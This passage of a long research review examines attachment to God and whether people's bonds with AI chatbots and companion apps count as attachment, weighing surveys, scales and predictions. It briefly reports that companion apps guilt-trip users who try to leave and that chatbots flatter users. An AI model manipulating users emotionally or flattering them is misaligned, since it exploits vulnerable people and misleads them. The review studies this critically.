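The benefit was narrower than later accounts suggest. Davis and Granqvist say that insecure people gained in mental health as well as in resolving their grief, but *Religion and emotional compensation* reports that increased religious importance made no difference to depression or other signs of adjustment. Insecure people may also have gained most because they started with more grief, since anxious people tend to take separations harder. The study had only 103 people, so any estimate of the difference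 between the secure and insecure groups will be rough.

It's also uncertain whether God helped. Brown and colleagues measured how important people's religious or spiritual beliefs were to them, not whether they felt close to God, so the comfort may have come from their congregations. Or people may find it easier to believe again when their grief is already lifting.

Evidence about other crises is weaker still. Davis and Granqvist offer a study of American student-athletes as an example of situational compensation. Among athletes who scored low on courage, those who felt secure with God had fewer depressive symptoms than those who didn't. But low courage is a personality trait, not a situation, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone turned to God because other people had failed them.

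### Can a substitute bond make someone secure?

Turning to God as compensation might only help a person cope, or it might change them by helping them develop what attachment researchers call "earned security". People with earned security had bad experiences with caregivers as children but can now discuss them calmly and coherently, as people with secure childhoods do. Therapists, partners and friends can all help someone develop it.

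Davis and Granqvist use a model by Mikulincer and Shaver to describe how the change would happen. Someone who repeatedly turns to a figure who calms her comes to see that figure as reliable and herself as worth caring for. In time this becomes part of how she sees herself in general, and she can draw on it to steady herself when something frightening happens. The process doesn't strictly require a human figure. Davis and Granqvist also think that human and divine attachments influence each other, so a woman who learned to trust God might find it easier to trust a husband.

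Attachment theory doesn't settle whether a relationship with God can change an insecure believer's working model of relationships. Working models change when new experience sharply and persistently contradicts them. A patient husband can contradict a woman's fear of abandonment by coming home every night for ten years. God's behaviour leaves far more to interpretation, and she will interpret it with the working model she already has. If she expects rejection, an unanswered prayer will look like rejection. But God never visibly loses patience with her or walks out, and her religion may keep telling her that she is loved.

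Researchers have become more cautious about the idea that religion can make insecure people more secure. In 2010, Granqvist and colleagues wrote that compensation through religion "might set in motion" a process of earned security. In 2021, Cherniak and colleagues reported that no systematic study had directly tested whether insecure people become more secure over time in this way. They also cited Granqvist's later view that it happens "by exception but not by default", because negative working models tend to persist.

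Most of the relevant evidence comes from therapy and religious programmes. Davis and Granqvist count only about a dozen published studies that tried to make people's attachment to God more secure, most of them seriously flawed. In 2011 Thomas and others gave group therapy to 26 Christian outpatients who had negative images of God. The patients became less anxious and less avoidant towards God, but there was no control group. In 2013 Rasar and others randomly assigned 30 Christian students to the same programme, a Bible study group or a waiting list. Neither the therapy nor the Bible study significantly reduced insecurity towards God, although both left students feeling more loved by God and more loving towards others. A later controlled study of 61 adults, using a different programme, also found no measurable improvement, though several participants described one in their journals.

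Thirty students divided among three groups are far too few to rule out a modest benefit. But so far, the improvement has appeared only when there was no comparison group. People usually enter therapy when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt somewhat better a few months later anyway.

Larger studies show that feelings about God and general distress tend to improve together. Currier and others followed 1,227 clients in spiritually integrated therapy and found that those whose religious distress fell faster also tended to recover faster psychologically, with a correlation of .39. The study doesn't show which improvement came first. In a Norwegian study of 56 patients, those who turned to God more during therapy were more depressed in the early phases, but their depression had eased more by the end. This looks a little like people relying on a substitute attachment figure and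 recovering, though they also had a therapist throughout.

However, in a programme that Jankowski and others ran for seminary students, those who were already the most secure with God gained the most. If that holds generally, a bond with God would do more to strengthen the security people already have than to make up for what they lack.

Researchers have barely examined whether any of this affects believers' relationships with other people. The studies that Davis and Granqvist describe mostly measured how participants saw God and themselves and how distressed they were. They seldom measured whether participants had become easier to live with or more willing to ask a friend for help. Their example of someone who became securely attached as an adult is Oprah Winfrey. Davis and Granqvist say that her relationship with God has been a steady comfort, but they give most of the credit for the change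 to her best friend.

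## Do people's bonds with chatbots count as attachment?

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether people's bonds with chatbots count as attachment. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argued in a working paper that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment, and he called the apps "hyper attachment objects" (HBS AI Institute, *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*). Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies did not demonstrate attachment (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

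Both sides of the debate look for the same four signs of attachment: closeness, a safe haven, a secure base and separation distress. The evidence for each is uneven and differs considerably between companion apps and general-purpose assistants.

### Closeness

In one study that De Freitas cites, Replika users rated their chatbot as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

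People who download Replika are often looking for a companion, though, so the ranking may reflect who they are as much as what the app does. A chatbot can also rank near the top because a user has few close friends. De Freitas cites another study, of 14 Replika users, who routinely used the app at lunch or before bed, possibly for hours. But attachment involves seeking someone out under threat, and routine use doesn't show that users do this.

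The most direct evidence about assistants comes from Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using Attachment Theory to Conceptualize and Measure the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships*. In a pilot study, they adapted a questionnaire that psychologists use to identify people's attachment figures. The adapted version had two questions for each attachment function. They gave it to 56 Chinese adults, aged 24 on average, who had used generative AI such as ChatGPT.

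| Function | Is AI among those you... | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | most enjoy spending time with? | 23% |
| Closeness | dislike being away from? | 45% |
| Safe haven | want with you when you're upset? | 20% |
| Safe haven | rely on for advice? | 75% |
| Secure base | would tell first about a success? | 16% |
| Secure base | can always count on? | 39% |

About twice as many people disliked being away from AI as especially enjoyed its company. Most people feel this way about their phones, but it would be an odd way to feel about a friend.

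A much larger survey, published in *Technology in Society* in 2026, covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. The news site Silicon Canals reported that at least a third of them showed one or more behaviours related to attachment, by their own account. According to *Chatbot Bonds*, an osna.fm news report that appears to describe the same survey, 35% missed their chatbot after a break from it and 60% used polite language with it. Politeness is poor evidence of attachment, since people are also polite to waiters. The researchers presumably didn't count it towards the "third", which would otherwise have been at least 60%.

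Many users also saw their chatbot as a friend, but people have plenty of friends who aren't attachment figures. osna.fm reports that over a third of chatbot users saw the chatbot as a friend, and that 48% of those using social chatbots such as Replika felt friendship. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, only 31% of 1,000 people who used language models for social or emotional purposes called their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said it was more complicated.

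Far fewer people say yes when the question is worded more strongly. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports a November 2025 poll of 1,000 American adults, in which just 6% said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. The poll included people who don't use chatbots, which explains part of the gap. It's also easier to admit to missing a chatbot than to having a romantic connection with one. Even among users, strong feelings seem to be unusual. In a study described in PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, average scores for emotional closeness were fairly low.

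### Safe haven

There is good evidence that some people find comfort in companion apps. Vivian Ta and colleagues analysed 1,854 public reviews of Replika and collected written answers from 66 users. According to Silicon Canals, people described companionship and a safe place to talk without fear of judgement. In a survey of students who used Replika, cited by Dolan, 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot.

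People who write reviews tend to have strong opinions, and neither study can show how common these experiences are. Experiments avoid some of this problem. In five studies published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, talking to an AI companion made people less lonely in the short term, and much of the effect seemed to come from feeling heard. These results show that a chatbot can comfort people, but not that they would choose to turn to it when upset.

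The benefit may also have little to do with the chatbot itself. In a study of 1,034 Americans and Canadians, which Silicon Canals also describes, some people told a chatbot about their past month and others wrote about it in a journal. Those who used the chatbot felt more socially connected afterwards, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen chatbot user would feel more connected than a randomly chosen journal writer about 54 times in 100. The researchers measured connection rather than relief, so the chatbot may still have been better at calming people.

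The evidence for attachment to AI assistants is weaker than it first appears. Yang and Oshio reported that 77% of their pilot group, or 43 of 56 people, used AI as a safe haven. But they counted anyone who answered yes to either of two questions, and 42 people said they relied on AI for advice. So only one person can have qualified solely through the other question, which was about being upset. Only 11 people wanted AI with them when they felt down. Some of the advice may have been about painful matters, but some was probably about routine tasks.

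The four-country survey offers better evidence. About 21% of respondents named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets, ahead of every person they knew. That figure is striking because the survey covered chatbots generally, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. However, people may tell a chatbot their secrets because they expect no consequences, much as they might confide in a stranger on a train. In the survey, 68% felt a sense of privacy with a chatbot and 57% valued not being judged. The 40% who said chatbots made them less lonely reported something closer to what attachment researchers mean by a safe haven.

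### Secure base

The evidence is weakest for the secure base. Yang and Oshio define it in the usual way, as support that gives a person the confidence to explore, but their two questions covered only whom people tell when they succeed and whom they can always count on. A chatbot could fill both roles without leading the user to explore any more than before.

Their total for this function also doesn't match their item counts. They reported that 75% of the pilot group used AI as a secure base, but only nine people said yes to the question about success and 22 to the one about counting on AI. Even if nobody said yes to both, the total would be 31 out of 56, or 55%. Either the total or at least one of the item counts must be wrong.

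De Freitas argues that users of companion apps also show this marker, but the studies that the HBS AI Institute picks out as examples are about closeness. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply decades of research on close relationships to chatbots and conclude that chatbots can offer "opportunities for growth". Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't establish whether users take those opportunities.

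The Yang and Oshio pilot, the four-country survey and the closeness rankings did not test whether a chatbot makes people explore more. To test this, researchers could have regular users talk to their usual chatbot, an unfamiliar one or nobody, and then let everyone choose between easy and hard tasks to do alone. The chatbots would have to give no help with the tasks, because users might choose harder ones if they had better instructions. If users were more willing to try hard tasks after talking to their usual chatbot than after talking to an unfamiliar one, the bond itself would probably be contributing to that willingness.

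This is a particular problem with assistants because they are so useful. Someone who has ChatGPT write her cover letter may apply for a job she would otherwise have skipped. But she may be no more confident than before, and may be unable to apply for the next job without ChatGPT's help.

### Separation distress

The most dramatic evidence comes from companion apps. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research in which some users grieved after a company changed their companion's personality. There are now enough studies of such losses for a systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*.

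With assistants, it's harder to tell distress from inconvenience. The 45% in the Chinese pilot who disliked being away from AI, and the 35% in the larger survey who missed their chatbot, may have missed a confidant or a way to write emails. A programmer who uses an assistant all day will be annoyed when it goes down, as she would be if her internet failed. To count as separation distress, the feeling should be about that particular chatbot and should persist even when the user has a working substitute.

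### Measuring anxiety and avoidance towards AI

After the pilot, Yang and Oshio built a questionnaire called the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale to measure attachment anxiety and avoidance towards AI. They began with 20 statements, ten for each dimension. They adapted most of these from questionnaires about relationships with people and pets, and drew the others from people's descriptions of how they felt when using AI. Sixty-three people rated how much they agreed with each statement. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding which statements people tend to answer alike, and kept the seven that most clearly fell into two groups.

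People who score high on the four anxiety items need affection from AI to feel accepted, often ask it for intimacy and commitment, often ask it to show more feeling, and wish its feelings for them were as strong as theirs for it. People who score high on the three avoidance items prefer not to show AI their deepest feelings, are uncomfortable opening up to it, and would rather not get too close.

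In the main study, 242 people completed the scale. Their answers were consistent within each of the two groups of items, and scores were fairly stable when 108 people took the scale again a month later, with a correlation of .69 for each dimension. So the scale seems to measure something consistent, but it isn't clear that it measures attachment.

Yang and Oshio describe anxiety towards AI as a need for reassurance combined with a fear of inadequate responses, but none of their four anxiety items mentions fear. They also left out abandonment, which is central to attachment anxiety between people, because they thought few people worry that AI will leave them. The average anxiety score was low, at 2.26 out of 7, so the typical participant disagreed with the statements. The researchers expected anxious people to use AI more often, but anxiety was unrelated to frequency of use.

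The avoidance items have a different problem. Someone who regards ChatGPT as office software would presumably agree that she doesn't want to get too close to it, so she would score as avoidant despite having no attachment to it. People with higher avoidance scores did use AI slightly less and think slightly worse of it, but we would expect the same of people who simply aren't keen on chatbots. Researchers have long had difficulty separating whether someone has an attachment from how secure it is, and the problem is worse here because most participants may have had none.

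The researchers warned that it "can be hasty" to assume that humans and AI form attachments, since AI can't choose to leave its users and can't touch them. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025), the press release for the study, repeats the 75% who sought advice and the 39% who saw AI as a constant presence, but states that the findings don't mean people currently form genuine emotional attachments to AI. The evidence better supports the study's more modest conclusion that people's attitudes to AI vary along two dimensions resembling anxiety and avoidance.

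Another questionnaire, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, measures something different. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed it in five studies with 1,259 people. According to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, it covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for AI. Emotional closeness includes comfort, but a person could use a chatbot in place of human contact or have moral regard for it without being attached to it. Researchers could therefore find "attachment" in a group of users with one scale but not with the other.

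### Are companions "hyper attachment objects"?

De Freitas argues that companion apps do more than resemble attachment figures. He notes that people can become attached to pets, celebrities and objects, but a celebrity doesn't know they exist and an object can't reply. A companion app replies immediately, adapts to the user, is consistently affirming, and carries little risk of rejection. He thinks it arguably exceeds human partners "in certain respects" because it combines so many of the things that lead people to form attachments.

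He is surely right that no friend is as available as a chatbot. But attachment theory doesn't say that the most responsive figure produces the strongest attachment. Infants whose mothers rebuffed them were still attached, only less securely. By that reasoning, if people do form a bond with a chatbot that always responds well, its responsiveness should make the bond calmer rather than stronger.

De Freitas partly allows for this. He distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment and suggests that the dysfunctional kind may develop when a companion becomes inconsistent, for example after an abrupt update or a bad response to someone in crisis. He doesn't think every user becomes addicted, or that attachment to a companion is necessarily harmful.

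He also argues that companion apps draw people in by seeming to need care themselves. The apps act as though they have feelings, and users may come to feel responsible for them. An audit of five large companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty, when users said they were leaving.

If someone opens Replika every night because she doesn't want it to feel lonely, she is caring for it, and Ainsworth didn't count a caregiver's bond as attachment. She may also want comfort from it, as many spouses both comfort and rely on each other. But long hours of use and high ratings of closeness could come from either giving care or seeking comfort, so these measures can't show that a user is looking to the app for security. The two would be easier to tell apart with an assistant that never claims to be lonely.

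### What the two sides disagree about

Impram, Szabo and colleagues examined what researchers had measured when they used words such as "attachment" and "addiction". As Dolan explains, they looked at research from 2010 to 2025 and separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from newer ones built on language models. They included 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed. The studies showed that people can have meaningful connections with machines, but did not show that these connections met the criteria for attachment or behavioural addiction.

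Others have complained about the same confusion. In a 2025 review of 30 studies of people and robots, Mitchell and Jeon argued that researchers rarely base their work on established theories of attachment. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, five of which used addiction frameworks even though they were examining something closer to attachment.

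The Impram review has its own weaknesses. The team lost the records of its original database search and later had to check each study against published records, and the resulting set isn't exhaustive. Some of the 12 studies were about robots, and the most recent appeared in 2025. The review shows that attachment is unproven in those studies, but it doesn't settle whether many users of today's companion apps are attached.

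Much of the disagreement with De Freitas is about evidence, because he takes signs of attachment from several different studies. If one group of users feels close to a chatbot and another grieves for one, that doesn't show that anyone does both, let alone also finds it a secure base. Impram and colleagues want evidence of a stable bond that serves all four attachment functions. Researchers could settle this by measuring all four in the same people over several months. They might well find attachment in some Replika users but not in most ChatGPT users.

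More data wouldn't settle what else counts as attachment. De Freitas includes bonds with celebrities and objects, which are unlikely to meet all four criteria. Someone who accepts those can easily include chatbots, while someone who insists on a secure base will exclude many companion-app users' bonds, even if they agree on how those users behave. Judging bonds by how closely they resemble the clearest cases, which is Gruneau Brulin's test, would avoid some of this disagreement. By that standard, some people's bonds with Replika resemble attachment fairly closely in comfort and grief, but much less clearly in the confidence they give. Most people's use of an assistant resembles it only slightly.

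There is no real dispute that people can have warm feelings toward AI without developing a disorder. Impram and colleagues describe involvement with AI as a wide spectrum rather than a single path from one to the other, and De Freitas's distinction between secure and dysfunctional attachment is compatible with that.

### Must the user think someone is there?

Many people who feel strongly about a chatbot don't think it's alive. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports a survey of 204 ChatGPT and Replika users and interviews with 30. Some participants described deep emotional attachments to chatbots while denying that they were sentient or deserved rights. The study calls this tension "bounded personhood".

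Whether a bond with a chatbot can be attachment depends partly on the definition. Davis and Granqvist's phrase "perceived living beings", taken literally, would exclude users who perceive only software. Ainsworth's definition wouldn't, because it depends only on the person who has the bond. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) similarly defines the bond with AI as one-way.

Yang and Oshio point to a learning theory in which belief would matter even less. If something is repeatedly present when a person's distress fades, the person may come to associate it with safety. A chatbot could become an attachment figure this way even if the user never thought anyone was there. A blanket could too, so this account is open to Gruneau Brulin's objection that feeling safe is too broad a test.

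Experiments suggest that people feel closer to an AI when they believe it is human, but can still feel close to it when they know it isn't. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) reports two online studies in which a total of 492 students spent 15 minutes on increasingly personal questions and received answers prepared in advance, either by people or by a language model. When the questions were most personal and students thought their partner was human, the AI's answers made them feel closer to their partner than human answers did, perhaps because those answers disclosed more. Telling students that their partner was an AI reduced the closeness but didn't eliminate it.

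In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Dubé, 2026), 307 people read ten answers from a potential partner's dating profile, all written by a language model. Labelling the profile as human or AI made no significant difference to their interest or closeness, though how human the answers seemed did matter. The label may have mattered less because rating a profile is a smaller commitment than spending 15 minutes getting to know someone. In nine other studies, with 6,282 people in total, participants found the same or similar responses more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them.

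All of this concerns first impressions, but attachments form slowly. A user's beliefs may also change with her state of mind. She might tell a researcher that her companion is just a program, yet turn to it as if it were a person after a panic attack. If attachment shows mainly under threat, how she acts after the panic attack is better evidence of it than what she told the researcher.

It therefore seems wrong to rule out attachment just because a user says the chatbot isn't alive. But her disbelief weakens the case for attachment if she treats the chatbot like a diary and feels better because she has put her troubles into words rather than because something answered.

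### Would another chatbot do?

Replaceability is a more serious objection because Ainsworth made irreplaceability part of the definition of attachment. If someone's usual chatbot is down and she is happy to confide in another, she may depend on chatbots, but she isn't attached to that one. This may well be true of most people who confide in assistants.

It can be hard, however, to identify what a chatbot user is attached to. Suppose a Replika user copies her companion's character and their shared history into another company's app, and feels she is still talking to the same companion. She is attached to the same figure even though the product and the underlying model have changed. Conversely, a company can keep the name and the app but change the model so much that users feel the companion has gone.

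People may not know whether a chatbot is replaceable to them until they lose it, just as many of us discover how much we relied on someone only when they leave. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes that researchers separate trouble adapting to the loss of a particular AI relationship from dependence on AI in general. The hypothesis, which nobody has established yet, is that trouble adapting to such a loss can predict lasting distress or interference with daily life that general dependence doesn't explain.

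Researchers could test whether a chatbot is irreplaceable to its regular users by offering them a different one that is just as capable and has notes on everything they told the old one. Because the new one would be just as convenient, users who still wanted the old one back, especially on a bad day, would be the most likely to be attached to it.

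## What does the research on God predict about chatbot users?

God is the best-studied attachment figure whom nobody sees, so research on believers may help predict what kind of bond different chatbot users will form. But predictions that rely on a trait God has and chatbots lack will probably fail.

### What God and a chatbot have in common

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and humans, but leaves out God, even though God matches a companion on several of the features he lists. Believers can turn to God at any hour, and many feel that God has a mind and understands them.

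Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, compare chatbots to God, calling them "quasi-omniscient, quasi-omnipotent, and disembodied". A chatbot draws on a vast body of text and is always available, and its conversations are private and free of judgement. Its lack of a body probably matters little, since adults can draw comfort from someone who isn't physically present.

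People who fear rejection should find both God and a chatbot easier to approach than a friend, because neither will gossip about them or exclude them from social events. A chatbot may be easier to confess to than God, because many believers fear God's judgement and presumably few users fear ChatGPT's.

### Where they differ

The most important difference between a chatbot and God is that a chatbot answers in words. A believer who expects rejection can read it into God's silence, but a user who expects coldness from a chatbot keeps getting warm replies within seconds. People's attachment patterns with other people should therefore carry over less strongly to a chatbot than to God, and this carryover should weaken over the months. Quick replies also make a chatbot more useful in a crisis, so people may turn to one more readily than to God.

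Chatbots also flatter and commiserate with their users, and RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) attributes part of their appeal to this. The God of most believers, by contrast, sometimes disapproves. Flattery may be comforting, but it is a poor secure base, because a woman whose chatbot calls every plan excellent can't tell from its praise whether she is ready for an interview. We should therefore expect chatbots to comfort people more than they embolden them.

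God is supposed to know everything, but a chatbot may forget what a user said last week. An anxious user could take the forgetting as proof that she doesn't matter, which should make anxious bonds more common, while an avoidant user might be relieved by it.

Users' bonds with chatbots also depend on the companies that run them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls AI companions "particularly precarious attachment figures" because an update can change their personality and a company can shut them down. Researchers who want to know what people bring to the bond therefore shouldn't measure it just after an update. RAND points out that companies also have strong financial incentives to make chatbots more appealing. Churches want people to come back too, but a company can change a chatbot's replies and measure whether people use it more, which a church can't do with God's replies. Commercial pressure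 should keep people using chatbots for longer than their need for comfort would.

Some companion apps also act as if they need the user, which God rarely does. De Freitas predicts that guilt-tripping users who try to leave will work best on the most attached, and that feeling responsible for the AI will help explain why some users withdraw from people. Research on God offers little guidance on these effects, so its predictions fit best when a chatbot doesn't plead for attention.

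Finally, a religion includes clergy, texts, moral teaching and other believers as well as God. A widower who prays more may also meet people at church, while one who talks to a chatbot stays at home. Chatbot users should therefore take longer than believers to reconnect with other people. Most people also don't grow up with a chatbot as they might with a religion, so they are more likely to pick up the habit from friends and partners than from parents.

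### Do lonely people see minds in machines and gods?

If people turn to God and to machines for the same reasons, loneliness should make both seem more like company. Three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) supported this idea. In the first, people who were generally lonely were more likely to attribute human qualities to gadgets.

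In the other two experiments, the researchers tried to make people feel lonely. In one, according to Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*, students watched a clip from *Cast Away* (about a man stranded on an island), a frightening clip from *The Silence of the Lambs*, or a sports comedy. Those who saw *Cast Away* were more likely to describe a pet in words such as "thoughtful", and reported stronger belief in God, ghosts and angels. The frightening film didn't have the same effect, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result. In the other experiment, people given a bogus computer forecast that they would be lonely later in life reported stronger supernatural belief than people told they would have company. Epley didn't expect any sudden conversions, though.

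Later results have been mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism* describes an online study of 178 people by Jennifer Bartz and two colleagues at McGill University. Lonely people humanised four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand, more than other people did. Attachment anxiety predicted this better than loneliness did, and attachment avoidance didn't predict it. People who had first written about someone they were close to humanised the gadgets less than people who had written about an acquaintance.

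But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, found "weak-to-no" support for that link among 885 Americans, whether the researchers asked about gadgets, pets or supernatural beings. A sample that size is usually large enough to detect a correlation as small as .10. The team didn't retest the film and forecast experiments, which tried to make people feel lonely. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, notes that later attempts to retest them had produced mixed results as well.

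Xiao and colleagues did not treat their result as final. In *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, their response to a reviewer, they note that many answers were at the bottom of the scale and that their measures of humanising correlated poorly with one another. They had also kept the 2008 gadgets, which may have seemed dated.

It takes much less imagination to find company in a chatbot that asks how your day went than in an alarm clock on wheels, so lonely and sociable users alike may feel that someone is there. Loneliness might therefore be an even weaker predictor for chatbots than for gadgets. Attachment anxiety looks like the better predictor, although the evidence for that is one study of 178 people.

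### Do religious people turn to AI?

In two surveys in 2025, of 348 and 347 Americans, Zheng and colleagues asked how often people prayed or attended services and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. More religious people sought it more often, with correlations of .31 and .33, so religious behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought this advice. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

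The data suggest that believers turn to chatbots for moral advice mostly out of general habit, rather than because they treat the chatbot as a minor god. Religious people asked for moral advice more often in general, including from sources unrelated to religion or AI, and this explained most of the link between being religious and asking chatbots. A tendency to regard chatbots as moral authorities explained a smaller part. Seeing chatbots as humanlike explained nothing more once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

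Some of the correlation may also come from how people fill in surveys. The questions about prayer, advice and AI all used the same seven-point scale from "never" to "once a day or more", so someone who tends to choose high numbers would look both devout and keen on chatbots.

Asking a chatbot whether it's wrong to lie to your mother is also different from seeking comfort from it, so the surveys are weak evidence about attachment. They are more relevant to the idea that chatbots fill a gap left by God. PsyPost's *People who are socially disconnected turn to religion* describes research in which religious belief helped socially isolated people make up for a lost sense of purpose. The researchers didn't know what non-believers used instead, and chatbots are an obvious candidate. But if chatbots mainly served as a substitute for God, we would expect less religious people to ask them for moral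 advice more often, and the surveys found that they ask less often.

### Five predictions

Research on God once had a problem with falsifiability, so each of these predictions comes with a result that would refute it. "Emotional use" means going to a chatbot for comfort or reassurance rather than for help with a practical task, such as a spreadsheet.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Who has made it |
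|---|---|---|
| 1. Anxious people form anxious bonds with chatbots, and avoidant people form distant ones. | In a large study, people's patterns with other people are unrelated to their patterns with the chatbot. | New inference from correspondence. Yang and Oshio supplied a way to measure it. |
| 2. Insecure people's emotional use rises suddenly after a loss or breakup. | It doesn't rise, or secure people's rises just as sharply. | Several sources propose compensation. The sudden rise is a new inference. |
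| 3. Secure people take up emotional use when people they trust do. | Secure people follow those close to them no more than insecure people do. | New inference from socialised correspondence. |
| 4. Secure people also turn to chatbots in a crisis, but return to human support. | They don't turn to chatbots, or six months later their emotional use is still as far above its old level as insecure people's. | New inference from situational compensation and the secure-base script. |
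| 5. A chatbot makes people more willing to act alone mainly when their bond with it is secure. | People with anxious bonds gain just as much. | De Freitas implies it. The test is a new inference. |

The effect in the first prediction should be small. Davis and Granqvist put the usual correlation between a person's attachment patterns in different relationships at .10 to .30, and the correlation for chatbots should be towards the low end because their replies are steady. Reliably detecting a correlation of .10 takes about 800 people, compared with about 200 for .20, so a null result from fifty users would not refute the prediction. Researchers should also exclude people who never confide in a chatbot, so as not to mistake a lack of interest for avoidance, although this will exclude some avoidant people too.

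The idea of compensation behind the second prediction already appears in research on chatbots. *"Death" of a Chatbot* cites research by Xie and Pentina in which people in distress who lacked human company became attached to a chatbot if they felt it offered support and security. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (2026) suggests that attachment to a companion may compensate for an unsatisfying social life, and *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) suggests that lonely users may approach companions as substitutes for people. The prediction that use will jump after a breakup, and jump more in insecure people, comes instead from the studies of sudden conversion and of adolescents after breakups. It could well fail, since both secure and insecure people became more religious after losing a spouse. Given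 the gadget study, anxious people are also more likely than avoidant ones to show the jump.

Everyone copies their friends to some extent, so a test of the third prediction has to compare the influence of people the user trusts with that of people she merely sees often. If a secure woman is as likely to pick up the habit of confiding in chatbots from a colleague at the next desk as from her sister, attachment has little to do with it. The prediction also implies that secure people whose families and friends avoid confiding in chatbots should mostly avoid it too.

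Experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business give the fourth prediction some support. People who had just described what they hid from their partner felt closer to God than a comparison group did, particularly if they had high self-esteem, which tends to go with low attachment anxiety. Other participants, who described what they hid from God, felt closer to their partner. So confident people, at least, seem able to rely on one relationship when another feels insecure. The idea that users will return to human support has weaker backing, because it comes from attachment theory in general rather than from studies of believers. A chatbot also has no congregation to lead users back to other people, and its maker profits if they stay. The differences between God and a chatbot cast more doubt on this prediction than on the other four.

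The fifth prediction has the least evidence. Its support from research on religion comes from one small experiment on divine protection and correlations in seriously ill patients. De Freitas makes a general version of the prediction when he argues that "dysfunctional" attachments prevent people from getting the benefits of attachment. He considers the evidence for chatbots as a secure base the most tentative of the four markers. An experiment could test the prediction by offering easy and hard tasks after a chat and comparing users with secure and anxious bonds.

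All five predicted patterns could also arise because unhappy people use chatbots more and feel worse about everything, including the chatbot. Researchers would need to measure general distress and loneliness as well. If attachment predicted nothing beyond those two, attachment theory would not be needed to explain the results, even if users behaved as predicted.

### One breakup, two users

Nadia and Owen are hypothetical 30-year-olds who use the same assistant at work and whose partners move out in the same week.

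Nadia is securely attached. Her sister sometimes talks her worries through with a chatbot, so Nadia has tried it once or twice too (prediction 3). In the first fortnight she uses it most nights, because it's two in the morning and she has already rung her sister twice that day. She asks it to help her plan what to say to her ex about the flat, and she has the conversation the next day (prediction 5). By September she is back to asking it about tax, and when something upsets her, she calls a friend (prediction 4).

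Owen is high in attachment anxiety. None of his friends confide in chatbots, and he didn't either before March. Within three days of the breakup with his girlfriend, he is talking to the assistant for two hours a night (prediction 2). He asks whether she will come back, feels better, and asks again in different words. When the assistant forgets her name, he is hurt and asks whether it's getting tired of him (prediction 1). He also works on a message about the flat, but he keeps asking for another draft and never sends it (prediction 5). In September he still talks to the assistant most nights.

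Users with different attachment patterns might have quite similar usage logs during the first two weeks. Whether they asked the same question again after getting an answer, and what they did the next day, would be better indicators of those patterns than the length of their conversations.

With correlations of .10 to .30, many anxious people will behave like Nadia and many secure people like Owen, so neither story alone could confirm or refute anything. But suppose that several hundred people like Owen gradually stopped asking whether the assistant was tired of them, and by September were as calm with it as people like Nadia. Prediction 1 would then be wrong about established bonds. The most likely reason would be that Owen asked a question every night and got an answer, which is the biggest difference between a chatbot and God.

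## Do attachment patterns predict who bonds with a chatbot?

Attachment anxiety modestly predicts who finds comfort in a chatbot. In three surveys, its correlations with comfort from a chatbot or closeness to one ranged from roughly zero to .50, so even the strongest left three quarters of the variation in comfort or closeness unexplained. Attachment avoidance predicts less, and researchers have hardly tested the predictions about breakups, friends, crises and confidence.

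| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Anxious people form anxious bonds with chatbots, and avoidant people form distant ones. | Partly supported. Anxious people tend to bond more, but the surveys didn't ask whether they worry more about the bond. Avoidant people trust chatbots less but don't clearly confide less. |
| 2. Insecure people's emotional use rises suddenly after a loss or breakup. | Untested in insecure people. A large study found no later rise after breakups in general. |
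| 3. Secure people take up emotional use when people they trust do. | Untested. |
| 4. Secure people also turn to chatbots in a crisis, but return to human support. | Untested. |
| 5. A chatbot makes people more willing to act alone mainly when their bond with it is secure. | Untested. |

### What anxious users do with ChatGPT

*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a general-purpose assistant. The researchers surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. Participants completed one questionnaire about how they related to romantic partners and another about their experiences with ChatGPT. The researchers also collected chat histories and analysed 19,930 short messages from the 105 that were long enough to use.

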